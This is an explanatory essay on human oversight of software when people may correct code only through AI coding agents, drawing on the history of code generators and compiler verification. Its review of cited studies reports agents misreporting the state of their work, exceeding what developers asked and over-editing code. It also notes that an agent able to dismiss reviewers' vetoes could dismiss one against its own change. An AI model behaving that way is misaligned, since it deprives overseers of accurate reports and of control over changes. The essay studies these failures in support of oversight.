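# How oversight changes when people can correct software only through an AI agent

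## What it means to correct software only through an agent

Software consists of instructions written in a formal language and stored in files, which together make up a codebase. For most of the history of computing, a programmer who found a mistake opened the file and typed the correction, a change known as a hand edit. Many programmers now leave the typing to coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run tools and repeat until a task is done. A few teams have gone further and banned hand edits. Under this arrangement, called agent-only correction, a person may read the code, point to the faulty line and refuse to release the software, but an agent has to make the change.

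Correcting software only through an agent may make people lose their understanding of it, or it may make them review it better. No known experiment isolates the effect of banning direct edits, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from older programs that generated code, studies of people working with agents, and accounts of teams that adopted the ban.

### How a change reaches the software

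A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that by itself can only continue a piece of text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes the agent as a harness around the model. The harness gives the model tools, such as one for running commands, runs the tools the model calls, and feeds the results back. In a wider sense, the harness also includes the instructions, tests and checks that shape the agent's work.

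*How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, illustrates the loop with the request "fix the failing tests". A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each new session starts without the previous conversation, so an instruction meant to last has to go into a file that the agent reads every session.

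Most teams do not let a change go straight into the working product, whoever wrote it. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, people work on a branch, a copy separate from the main version. Git, the program underneath, can then show a diff of the lines the change adds, removes or alters. The author opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues then comment on the diff line by line, automated tests run, and someone merges the change once the required reviews and checks succeed. A check is a gate if it blocks a change until it is satisfied, and a convention if people are merely supposed to carry it out and can skip it when they are busy.

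### Reading, vetoing and writing

The term "human oversight" of code lumps together three powers. People can read the files or the diff, they can veto a change by blocking, reverting or stopping it without the agent's help, and they can write a change themselves. Agent-only correction removes only the power to write changes.

The veto covers stopping and undoing the agent's work as well as refusing it. A person using Claude Code can make the agent ask before each edit, stop it mid-task by pressing a key, and rewind the files to an earlier state. After a merge, GitHub can generate a pull request that undoes it, so nobody has to type code to remove the faulty lines. But a veto can only return the software to a state it has already been in. If the bug was there from the beginning, there is no good version to go back to, and a person or an agent has to write one. Rewinding the files also doesn't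 undo what the code has already done to a database or a customer's bill.

The EU AI Act, though written for other purposes, also emphasizes the power to veto. Its requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, include the ability to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to halt the system with a stop button. Most of these are vetoes, but "override" is ambiguous because a person can override an answer by refusing it or by supplying a different one.

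In practice the three powers are harder to separate. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required approval counts only if the reviewer has write permission for the repository. A team that enforced the ban by removing people's write permission would therefore also disqualify them as reviewers. The team can instead let only a named app push changes to the main branch, though administrators can still push to it. If a reviewer vetoes a change by requesting changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the veto, unless the team has reserved dismissal for particular people. An agent whose account can dismiss vetoes could therefore dismiss one against its own change.

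### Four arrangements

Free hand editing, in which people and agents both change whatever they like, is common. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analyzed a public collection of logged agent sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them. One risk is that a person's wrong edits can hinder the agent. Tan, Meng and colleagues also planted small, plausible, wrong edits in the code that an agent was repairing, with messages presenting them as the user's work. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, although the two strongest lost less than two points each. Every planted edit was wrong by design, so the experiment does not show what happens when a person types a correct fix.

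In the second arrangement, people can edit code by hand only in reserved places. Older code generators allowed this by leaving marked regions unchanged when they ran again. In the third, only the agent can correct the code, and people review its work. In the last, people neither write nor read the code. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports this rule at a team that makes access-control software. A team can also fall between two rows of the table. For example, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that bans hand-written code and makes human review optional.

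| Arrangement | Who writes changes | Do people read the code? | What can people veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand editing | People and agents, anywhere | Yes | Any change |
| Hand editing in reserved places | People in marked parts, a machine elsewhere | Yes | Any change |
| Agent-only correction with human review | Agents | Yes, before merging | Any change |
| Neither writing nor review by people | Agents | No | The product, judged by its behavior |

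The last two rows differ greatly in oversight, though they are easy to confuse because both produce a codebase that no person has edited by hand. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison reserves the term "vibe coding" for code that nobody has reviewed. By that usage, a team that bans hand edits but reviews all its code is not vibe coding.

### One error, corrected twice

Suppose a shop adds 20% tax to its prices and a customer buys three items at 0.99 each. The till's software rounds the tax on each item from 0.198 to 0.20, so it charges 0.60 in tax. The shop's accountant adds the prices first, takes 20% of 2.97 to get 0.594, and rounds that to 0.59, a penny less than the till charged.

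No one can tell from the code alone who is right. Sharpston's (2008) opinion for the EU's Court of Justice in *J D Wetherspoon*, a pub chain's tax dispute, repeats a tribunal's list of the levels at which a business might round: the item, the line on the receipt, the supply, the whole basket or the accounting period. Sharpston found that no EU directive on value-added tax specifies a level, and warned that rounding at a lower level makes a significant total distortion more likely. Software still has to round at some level. The documentation of GOBL, a tool for electronic invoices, describes calculation per item, per line and on the total, and GOBL itself uses the total. Suppose the shop has also chosen the total.

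A programmer correcting this by hand finds the line that computes the tax and replaces it. The diff marks the old line with a minus and the new one with a plus:

```diff
- tax = sum(round(price * 0.20, 2) for price in prices)
+ tax = round(sum(prices) * 0.20, 2)
```

The old line rounds each item before adding it to the sum, while the new one rounds only the total. A colleague reads the two lines, the tests run, and the change is merged.

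Under agent-only correction, the programmer instead writes an instruction saying that three items at 0.99 should carry 0.59 in tax, so the agent should round once, on the total. The agent finds the calculation, edits the line and runs the tests. It may also add a test for the three-item basket and, if the programmer asks, record a rule, "round tax once, on the basket total", in the file it reads at the start of each session. With these additions, the diff it presents covers a calculation, a test and a rule, and the programmer has to read all of it. If something is wrong, the programmer writes another instruction and gets another diff.

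The recorded rule is optional but more important than it looks. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) groups typing a fix with telling an agent to make it, because both repair a single product of the process. Morris contrasts them with changing the harness so that the process stops producing the fault. Teams that type fixes by hand can still write the rule down, and a team that obeys the ban can dictate one-line fixes all day without ever improving the harness.

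The wording of the instruction matters too. Suppose the programmer had written only that the tax on this basket was a penny too high. An agent could always round the total down, and the new test would pass, since 0.594 rounded down is also 0.59. But a single item at 0.99 would then carry 0.19 in tax instead of 0.20. *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, guidance from the UK tax authority HMRC, states that rounding down is generally not appropriate for retailers.

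### What oversight needs

To keep the till accurate, somebody has to notice the extra penny, understand where it comes from, get it corrected, and confirm that the correction fixed it and changed nothing else. In the philosophical and legal literature, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists more general conditions. A person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access to it (roughly, knowing what they need to know about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Noticing, understanding and confirming all require epistemic access. Getting the error corrected requires causal power, and when people can correct software only through an agent, they can exercise any causal power beyond refusal only through the system they are overseeing.

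Whether someone notices an error depends little on who edits the code. The accountant found the missing penny by comparing a receipt with an independent calculation, and would have found it under any of the four arrangements. A test catches such an error only if someone chooses a case that exposes it. Both methods give 0.20 for one item at 0.99 and 0.40 for two, so a test on either basket would have passed for years with the error in place.

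The two routes first differ in how much the programmer has to understand. A programmer who types the fix must first find the line and see that the rounding happens inside the sum. A programmer who instructs an agent can do the same work, as the precise instruction above shows, but can also give the vague instruction without doing it.

Developers often have to ask an agent more than once to get a correction made. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 logged sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. Only 9.33% were visibly resolved in the log, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction from the developer. The data cannot show whether developers would have been quicker typing the fix themselves, because the logs don't record edits made by developers who gave up on the agent.

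Confirming is harder because the agent's own report is weak evidence. In 22.58% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported the state of its work, and in 10.20% it had gone beyond what the developer asked for. These percentages cover only cases that drew a complaint, so they don't measure how often agents fail overall. They are still a reason to check a claim like "done, all tests pass" against the diff.

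An agent may over-edit, changing more of the code than the correction asked for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) measured this by planting small bugs in 400 short Python programs, so that the smallest possible repair was known. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. When three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs without knowing their origin, they nearly always judged the one with less excess editing easier to review. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third. The study used isolated functions of about ten lines rather than whole codebases, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its numbers may not apply to a working team. Somebody still has to read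 the diff, though, because passing tests cannot show that a correction left everything else alone.

The ban could plausibly harm this work. A person who no longer has to find and rewrite the faulty line can stop at describing the symptom, and must then check a possibly larger change made by the system whose work is in doubt. The ban could just as plausibly help, because people have to put each correction into words that they can keep as a test or a rule, and because they review a diff they didn't write.

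## How code generators dealt with changes made by hand

Programmers were losing hand-made corrections to code generators long before coding agents existed. A code generator is a conventional program that produces code from a model or specification by fixed rules. A model here is a structured description of the software, such as a diagram of its parts and the data that passes between them. In model-driven development, people change the model and rerun the generator, which rewrites the code files from scratch. If someone has corrected one of those files by hand, the new version overwrites the correction. A coding agent edits existing files instead of regenerating them from a model, so it doesn't destroy hand edits in quite this way.

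People edited generated files because the models left things out. *Towards Round-Trip Engineering of Code Fragments Embedded in Models* (Almutairi, Zolotas and Kolovos, 2022) gives the example of a water boiler. The model has one component that compares the actual temperature with the target and another that switches the boiler on or off, and it shows which values pass between them. It cannot express how the second component decides, so the generator leaves a blank in the code for a programmer to fill in. The next time the generator runs, it replaces the programmer's code with a blank. Better models might not have removed the need for handwritten code, because the prevailing view, according to *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Integrating Handwritten and Generated Code* (Greifenberg, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2015), is that models alone cannot yield a complete non-trivial program.

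### Changing the model instead of the code

The simplest remedy is to ban edits to generated code, so that anyone who wants a change makes it in the model or the generator. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have always worked this way, and Samek (2012), in *Turning automatic code generation upside down*, asks why modeling tools don't. Samek answers that their output is often unusable as it stands, because it is incomplete, comes in files the programmer didn't choose, or fits badly with other code. Samek's company offers a free tool that instead inserts generated code into hand-written files at places the programmer has tagged.

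Where the ban works, one correction can reach many places. Dragaš, Todorović and colleagues observe in *A Novel Approach to Integration of Manual Changes in Generated Code* that a mistake in a generator appears everywhere the generator has written code, and so does the fix. Almutairi and colleagues argue that reviewers can check and authorize changes more easily when all of them are in the model than when some are in the code, but they did not test this with reviewers.

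The drawback is that the model has to hold everything. One way to do this is to add variables, conditions and arithmetic to the modeling language until it becomes a programming language. An easier way is to store pieces of ordinary code in the model as text, which the generator copies into its output. Almutairi and colleagues describe this as popular among practitioners, though it ties the model to one programming language and means programmers write that code without an editor that completes it and flags errors. Some commercial tools accept additions only through the tool itself. Dragaš and colleagues note that everyone who needs to change the code then has to learn the tool and have access to it, which can cause licensing problems when several companies maintain the software.

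A ban on changing generated code by hand is also only a convention if people can ignore it. In the foreword to Stahl, Völter and colleagues' *Model-Driven Software Development* (2006), Krzysztof Czarnecki writes that in most software projects people don't keep models up to date with the code, and the models become useless. He is describing design models in general, many of which were never used to generate code. But a team that generates code from an outdated model loses every correction made only in the code.

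### Protected regions

A protected region is a marked part of a generated file. When the generator runs again, it keeps any hand-written content in that region. Suppose the shop with the rounding error has a model of its till, in which a basket has two operations, `tax` and `item_count`. The generator could produce the Python file below. The markers follow the wording of Acceleo, a generator from the open-source Eclipse project.

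```python
class Basket:
    def tax(self, prices):
        # Start of user code tax
        total = sum(prices)
        return round(total * 0.20, 2)
        # End of user code

    def item_count(self, prices):
        # Start of user code item_count
        return len(prices)
        # End of user code
```

The generator wrote the class, the operation names and the markers, and a programmer wrote the three lines between them. On the next run, the generator reads the existing file and saves the text of each region under the identifier in its opening marker, here `tax` and `item_count`. It then regenerates the file, using the saved text for a region, if there is any, instead of the default. This overwrites anything a person typed outside the regions.

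Somebody therefore has to decide in advance where people may write. MCreator's *Combining generated code with custom code* justifies its fixed regions by saying that it is hard to anchor text at arbitrary places when both the generator and the model can change. Tools also differ in how they recognize a hand edit. In Eclipse Epsilon's *The Epsilon Generation Language (EGL)*, each region has an on/off switch, and the generator replaces the contents of any region that is off in the existing file. A programmer who corrects the code in such a region but forgets to turn the switch on will lose the correction. MetaCase's *Filename merge with MD5 protected block* describes a safer method, in which the generator stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the text, with each block. If the checksum no longer matches the text, somebody has edited the block, and the generator keeps the edited version.

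#### Renaming the operation

Suppose somebody renames `tax` to `vat` in the model, and the generator builds its identifiers from the operations' names. The generator saves the programmer's two hand-written lines under `tax`, writes a new operation called `vat`, and looks for text saved under `vat`. It finds none, so it fills the region with the default, and the two lines no longer belong to any region. If the default is to return zero, the till stops charging tax.

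Acceleo users repeatedly had trouble keeping handwritten code when they regenerated their files. Koos (2010), in *[Acceleo]How to protect user code by signature changes*, asked how to protect it when a signature changes, and Norman (2011), in *[Acceleo 3.1] Problem with identifiers of protected*, reported that renaming an operation lost the code written for it. Laurent Goubet of Obeo, a company that supports Acceleo, replied to Norman that any change to a protected section's identifier moves its text to a separate ".lost" file. Eclipse's current manual still describes such a "lost file", and the summary printed after each run includes the number of lost files.

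Eclipse Epsilon's generator instead leaves the orphaned text out of the new file and issues a warning. According to Four Js' *Lost POINT or BLOCK*, a third tool turns the text into comments at the end of the regenerated file and labels it "LOST", so that a person reading the file will see it. With all three tools, the program stops running the correction until a person puts it back.

Goubet advised Norman to build the identifier from the permanent ID that the modeling tool gives each element, which survives a rename. This works only if the tool provides such an ID. Almutairi and colleagues point out that the IDs exposed by the modeling tool Simulink depend on an element's location and can change when somebody moves or renames it.

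The name of the file can cause the same trouble. In the manual's example, Acceleo takes both the region's identifier and the file name from the name of the class. If someone renamed `Basket` to `Cart`, the generator would find no file with the new name, so it would create one with default contents and leave the corrections in the old file. A published standard for such generators tried to prevent this by giving each file a lasting ID. Goubet (2009), in *File unique id is not useable*, argued that no tool could implement the idea satisfactorily, because a private list of files would fail when colleagues generated the same files on their own machines, while an ID written into each file would add unwanted text and the tool might still have to search the whole disk to find it.

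Hand-written code could be lost even when its identifier hadn't changed. In *[Acceleo] Problem with the deleted protected zones* (2017), a user found that an old version of Acceleo had replaced hand-written code with defaults, although the markers were the same. Acceleo created no lost file and gave no error message. The user's Git diff showed the damage, including a deleted logging call and a set of starting values turned into comments. The user traced the fault to a template that ran twice, first to check whether it would produce any text and then to write it. Acceleo seems to have discarded the saved code after the first run. Goubet was almost certain that newer versions had the same bug.

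These cases show that protected regions can fail silently, and that a reviewer who reads the diff after each run can catch the failure. The failure rate can't be estimated from them, because people post in support forums when something has gone wrong.

### Keeping hand-written code in separate files

A generator can safely overwrite a file that contains only its own output. Several mechanisms therefore keep hand-written code in separate files and connect it to the generated code through features of the programming language.

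The best-known method is the generation gap pattern, which John Vlissides described in 1998. For the till, the generator would write a class called `BasketBase` with a default version of `tax`. A programmer would write a second class, `Basket`, that inherits everything from `BasketBase` but replaces `tax` with a corrected version. The rest of the program uses `Basket`. When the generator runs again, it overwrites only `BasketBase`, so the correction survives.

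Renaming the operation now causes a different problem. `BasketBase` has an operation called `vat`, while `Basket` still has the corrected `tax`. The hand-written lines are still there but no longer replace anything. Some languages can check for this and stop the program from building. Python doesn't, so any part of the program that calls `vat` gets the generated default. Stephane Begaudeau, also of Obeo, recommended this kind of replacement to Norman for languages that allow it. Begaudeau accepted that the code might stop compiling after a change to the model, but reasoned that at least it wouldn't end up in a lost file.

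The pattern also adds a lot of classes. According to Greifenberg and colleagues, the basic form requires programmers to create the second class even when they have nothing to put in it. In an extended version, the generator avoids the empty classes by checking whether a hand-written class exists, so programmers have to run it again after adding a hand-written class.

Delegation avoids inheritance by having the generated class call a separate hand-written object for any task that the generator couldn't fill in. The programmer can supply these missing parts but can't replace others. Partial classes, available in C# and some other languages, split one class across several files, which the compiler joins. They need little extra structure, but they don't prevent a hurried programmer from editing the generated file. Dragaš and colleagues therefore advise tool builders to check at least whether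 anyone has changed the generated files since the generator last ran.

Greifenberg and colleagues compared eight mechanisms against five criteria. The table covers six of the mechanisms and three of the criteria. File merging here means that a separate tool combines generated and hand-written files after the generator has finished.

| Mechanism | Is hand-written code in its own file? | Can it replace generated code? | Can the generator run without checking for it? |
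|---|---|---|---|
| Generation gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extended generation gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delegation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partial classes | Yes | In some languages | Yes |
| File merging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected regions | No | No | No |

Protected regions look worst on the five criteria, but they are useful when a team needs a piece of generated code to run as written, for example a tax rule that every shop in a chain has to follow. Greifenberg, Hölldobler and colleagues (2015) note in the extended version of *Integration of Handwritten and Generated Object-Oriented Code* that delegation and protected regions both guarantee this, because people can add code only in designated places. They conclude that no mechanism is best overall. Their criteria came from the literature and from about a decade of building such tools. They didn't test the mechanisms on programmers, and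 none of the criteria concerns how easily a person can read the result.

### The dispute over protected regions

Practitioners disagreed about whether protected regions were acceptable. In *Making changes to generated code*, a thread on a forum for the language-building tool JetBrains MPS, Massard asked how to keep changes to generated code. A respondent said that MPS had no protected regions and that using them was "no good practice at all", and recommended inheritance or putting the code in the model. Massard chose inheritance for the Java code, and replied that embedding code in the model could get complicated because that code needs context.

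*Generation Gap Pattern vs Protected Regions in Xtext MDD* (2011) makes the case for protected regions. It is a blog post about a question from Daniel Dietrich, who had written a protected-region extension for the language tool Xtext. Dietrich disliked the generation gap pattern because it nearly doubled the number of classes for purely technical reasons. The post's author agreed that the pattern suited some projects, but not those where the model supplied only about a fifth of the final code and people wrote the rest. The pattern also fails where the target language has no inheritance, as with XML, a format for structured data. Even if nobody edits the generated base classes, programmers still meet them while debugging, when they most need a clear structure.

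People also disagreed about version control. If generated code is in its own files, a team can leave those files out of the shared repository and regenerate them when needed. A file with protected regions has to be committed whole, because it contains the only copy of the code written by hand. According to Dietrich, some people called this a disaster. Dietrich thought it was redundant but harmless, and even useful while the generator was still changing, since the team could go back to output that had worked.

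Whether the regions reliably keep their contents matters more than either complaint. *Preserving and Synchronising Hand-Written Text in Model-to-Text Transformation* (Almutairi, 2022) answers critics who fear losing text by saying that many tools, including Acceleo and Eclipse Epsilon's, ensure that they do. The Acceleo threads contradict this, and so do Greifenberg and colleagues, who say that nobody can guarantee it. These cases suggest that the critics were right about the risk of losing text. But their alternative isn't available in every language, and it can leave a correction intact but without effect.

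### Carrying hand edits back into the model

Round-trip synchronization carries changes made in generated code back into the model it came from, so that the two agree. People could then edit either one.

The modeling-tool maker No Magic gives the example of an operation called `getInstance`. The tool generates the operation, a programmer adds code to it outside the tool, and somebody renames it `Instance` in the model. When the tool generates the code again, it changes the name and keeps the programmer's code, because it tracks changes in both the model and the code. Acceleo's name-based regions could not handle this kind of rename.

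Round-trip engineering works less well when people have changed the code and the model at the same time. When No Magic's tool updates the model, it treats all the changes in the code as new items and adds them. It also restores anything missing from the model file, even if nobody has touched the code, so items that people deliberately removed from the model can come back. Samek concluded that round-trip engineering "simply does not work well enough in practice", though Samek had a competing product to promote and gave no measurements.

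Almutairi and colleagues proposed something more limited, which they call sync regions. A sync region looks like a protected region, but its opening marker names one element of the model and one attribute of that element, such as the boiler switch and its behavior. After editing the code, the programmer runs a program that works in three steps:

1. It finds every sync region and checks that the element and attribute exist and that the text is of the right type.
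2. It compares regions that refer to the same attribute. If one still matches the model and another differs, it takes the different text as the new value. If two regions hold different new values, it stops with an error and leaves the model alone.
3. It copies the new text into the model.

The model is then complete again, and the next run of the generator reproduces the hand edit instead of destroying it.

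The prototype passed ten tests of matching and conflicting values and seven of damaged or mismatched regions. It also synchronized files in Java, Python, HTML and Ruby correctly. However, processing time grew much faster than the number of files. With one region per file, 2,000 files took about 41 seconds and 10,000 took about 1,199 seconds, roughly 29 times as long. The largest test, with five regions in each of 10,000 files, took an hour and 46 minutes. Almutairi and colleagues suspected a fault in the implementation and noted that real projects rarely generate that many files.

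The tests covered the method's intended use, and most of its limits arise outside that use. Nobody may change the model between generating the code and synchronizing it. If someone edits the stored code directly in the model, the next synchronization overwrites that edit, which is the original problem in reverse. If someone deletes a region along with its markers, the program doesn't detect this. Preserved code can also become wrong when its surroundings change. For instance, if someone renames the boiler's `temperatureDifference` input in the model, the hand-written code still refers to the old name. That code would at least fail to compile, but Almutairi and colleagues warn that a change to the model can also alter what the preserved code means without causing any error.

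The researchers did not test sync regions with users because they considered the benefit of writing code in a proper editor too well known to need an experiment. They thought a comparison with protected regions would be much more interesting but hard to generalize from, because the result would depend on the team, the language and the size of the hand-written parts.

### Merging old edits with new output

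Merging lets people edit any part of a generated file. A simple merge compares the edited file with the newly generated one. If a line appears only in the edited file, this comparison can't show whether the programmer added it or the generator stopped producing it. Almutairi explains that three-way merging resolves this by also comparing both files with the version they descend from, which here is the generator's previous output. If only one side has changed a line, the merge takes that side's version. If both have changed it in different ways, a person has to resolve the conflict.

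The till can produce such a conflict. Suppose the generator had written the faulty tax calculation, the programmer corrected the rounding, and somebody then changed the tax rate in the model from 20% to 25%:

```python
# previous output
tax = sum(round(price * 0.20, 2) for price in prices)
# programmer's correction
tax = round(sum(prices) * 0.20, 2)
# new output
tax = sum(round(price * 0.25, 2) for price in prices)
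```

The shop wants both the new rate and the corrected rounding, but the two changes are on the same line, so a line-by-line merge can't combine them. If the programmer resolves the conflict by keeping the corrected line, the till charges the old rate.

Some researchers used ordinary version control to handle changes made by hand, and had the generator submit its output on a branch, as if it were another developer. Dragaš and colleagues note that a line-based merge can combine two acceptable changes into code that won't compile, and can report conflicts over indentation. They add that in web software, where one change to a model can affect many files, developers may have to resolve many conflicts.

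The code generator SeamlessMDD is designed to reduce conflicts with hand edits by generating less code. It compares the new model with the previous one and updates only the code that the differences affect. It parses that code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure, and inserts, changes or removes individual branches rather than lines of text. Hand edits anywhere in the code take precedence over generated changes, even when the edits are mistaken.

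When the model and the code conflict, SeamlessMDD lets the user choose how to resolve it. In an example based on a car-rental application, a developer writes an operation for posting reviews directly in the code, and a colleague, unaware of this, adds the same operation to the model. The system reports that the operation already exists and offers to skip generating it, generate it under another name, or replace the hand-written version. It can show the resulting diff before changing anything.

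Building such a generator for a single type of file took an average of 20 person-hours, compared with two for a conventional generator that overwrites the file.

### What happened in industrial use

SeamlessMDD is an open-source version of the core of a tool that its developers built with the engineering company Schneider Electric. Schneider Electric adapts a large software product to each client's needs, and because the product can control physical equipment, errors could kill people. Dragaš and colleagues report that five teams used the tool on ten projects over two years. Under ideal organization, a requirement that had taken a team three weeks on average now took two or three days. The share of hand-written code fell gradually as the tool came to cover more of the product. These figures come from the tool's builders and have no comparison group. Dragaš and colleagues don't report error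 counts from before and after, and they didn't test whether developers who changed the model knew the resulting code less well than those who had written it.

The rest of this evidence (the forum threads, the comparison of mechanisms and the tests of sync regions) is also about whether a hand edit survives, not what people understand. The few remarks on understanding are opinions. Dragaš and colleagues say that generated code often ignores a team's conventions and that developers can find it incomprehensible, particularly if its designers assumed that only a generator would change it. Aspect-oriented programming can insert hand-written code into generated operations from a separate file. Greifenberg and colleagues say this makes the order in which a program runs harder to follow, because the inserted code isn't visible where it takes effect.

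An episode at Schneider Electric comes closer to evidence about readers. The code generator had to insert lines into an existing class whose code and comments followed a very specific layout. The new lines compiled and ran correctly, but developers soon complained that the result was unreadable and impossible to maintain. Changing a template wasn't enough because the layout varied within the class and between projects, so the generator's builders had to make it examine the surrounding code and match its style.

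## How generated code was checked when nobody read it

The developers at Schneider Electric needed readable generated code because they still had to work in it. Programmers who use a compiler rarely look at the machine instructions it produces, because they correct mistakes in the source code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe how tests and proofs replaced checking every machine instruction as that became less practical. They compare compilers with the coding agents that wrote a healthcare platform, but warn that agents, unlike compilers, have to infer what people want from incomplete instructions.

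### Conformance test suites

A conformance test suite is a fixed collection of programs whose correct results follow from the published definition of a programming language. A tester compiles and runs each program, then compares its results with the expected ones. Frances Holberton and Elizabeth Parker of the US National Bureau of Standards published such programs for FORTRAN in 1973.

The method requires a written definition of the language, because without one nobody can say which results are correct. It also requires a deterministic compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, a compiler could pass a test once and fail the same test later.

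Even a deterministic compiler may mishandle programs unlike those it was tested on. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that fixed test suites were inadequate for quality control because they rarely contain unusual combinations of language features. Code generators are among the programs likely to produce such combinations.

### Random differential testing

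Yang and colleagues looked for the missing cases with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. If two versions print the same number and a third prints a different one, the third is probably wrong.

This requires deterministic compilers and test programs with exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behavior, such as overflowing a signed integer, that leave a program with no defined meaning. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose among several behaviors. Csmith avoids the undefined behaviors and makes sure no result depends on the compiler's choices.

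In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Programmers often try to avoid compiler bugs by turning off optimization, the changes a compiler makes to speed up a program, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with it off. These counts don't measure how often ordinary programs run into the bugs.

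Comparing compilers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suspected this was because most bugs occur in stages where compilers differ internally. But in an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson found many shared errors among separately written versions of a program.

### Proving a compiler correct

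A correctness proof covers every program that a compiler might receive, while testing covers only a sample. In 1967, John McCarthy and James Painter published such a proof for a compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions. A proof of this kind starts from exact definitions of what an expression means and what each machine instruction does. For `price + tax`, it shows that if the instructions for `price` and for `tax` each compute the right value, the instructions joining them compute the sum. Longer expressions are built from shorter ones, so the same argument covers expressions of any length.

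Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes a proof for a much larger compiler, CompCert, which handles most of the C language. Leroy used Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to show that the generated code behaves exactly as the source program specifies. According to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), CompCert took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq.

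The proof depends on correct definitions of the source language and the machine's instructions, and it covers only part of the compiler. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's front end, an unproved part that processes the source code first. These bugs caused CompCert to produce wrong programs without warning. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's definition of the machine's instructions left out a limit on the size of a number. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

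A proof also applies only to the version of the compiler it was written for. Every revision requires new proofs, which *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as an obstacle to improving compilers.

### Checking each translation separately

Translation validation checks a compiler's output each time the compiler runs, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. A separate program, the validator, compares the source program with the translated one and tries to prove that they behave alike. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the method in 1998. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) recounts that they demonstrated it on one program translated into C from Signal, a language for control systems. George Necula later applied it to GCC's optimizations, one stage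 at a time.

A validator could check a compiler's change by turning the code before and after it into logical formulas and having a solver search for an input on which they disagree. Suppose a compiler tried to speed up the shop's till by rounding the tax once per basket instead of once per item. The solver might find that the two versions differ by a penny on a basket of three items at 0.99, even if nobody had thought to test that basket. *Gauntlet* (2020) used this approach on compilers for network equipment, and notes that comparing the program after every stage also identifies the stage that introduced the error.

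The validator would reject the till's new code even though the shop wants the new result, because it can check only whether the two versions agree. Compiler tests and proofs have the same limit. If a programmer writes the wrong rounding rule in the source code, a correct compiler reproduces the mistake. People could stop reading machine instructions because they still read and corrected the source.

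Translation validation doesn't require a deterministic compiler, since it checks whatever output the compiler produces. But it needs exact definitions of the source and target languages, and Pnueli and colleagues also tailored their validator to the form of code their translator generated. A faulty validator could accept a faulty translation, so some developers prove the validator correct instead of the translator. *DeCompCert* (2026) gives the example of CompCert's register allocator, which decides where the processor will hold each value. A proved validator checks the allocator's results, so nobody has to verify the allocator itself.

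### Qualified generators in aviation

Aviation engineers may skip reviewing generated source code if they have qualified the generator. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE set out the rules in DO-178C, which covers airborne software, and DO-330, which covers the tools engineers use to make it. In its guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts these standards as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its regulations.

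*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from the two bodies' user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a code generator needs qualification only if engineers rely on it instead of verifying the generated code independently. Projects typically leave their compilers unqualified, because testing the finished software also tests what the compiler produced.

The amount of evidence depends on how critical the software is, from level A (the most critical) to level D, and on what damage the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a checking tool can only miss one. The table gives the required tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest.

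| Software level | Tool that can introduce an error | Tool that can only miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 has to meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 at TQL-5. The forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a generator that turns diagrams into level A source code which nobody reviews against the diagrams. At TQL-5, engineers can treat the tool as a black box and need no evidence of how its developers built it.

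In *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon (2013) describes how the tool's user and its developer share the work. The user writes down what the project needs the tool to do. The developer turns this into detailed requirements, designs the tool and tests it against them. These requirements have to specify how the tool responds to failures, so that it doesn't emit wrong code. The user then installs the tool where the project will run it and tests whether it meets the project's needs. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise any outside components the tool relies on, such as routines for handling files.

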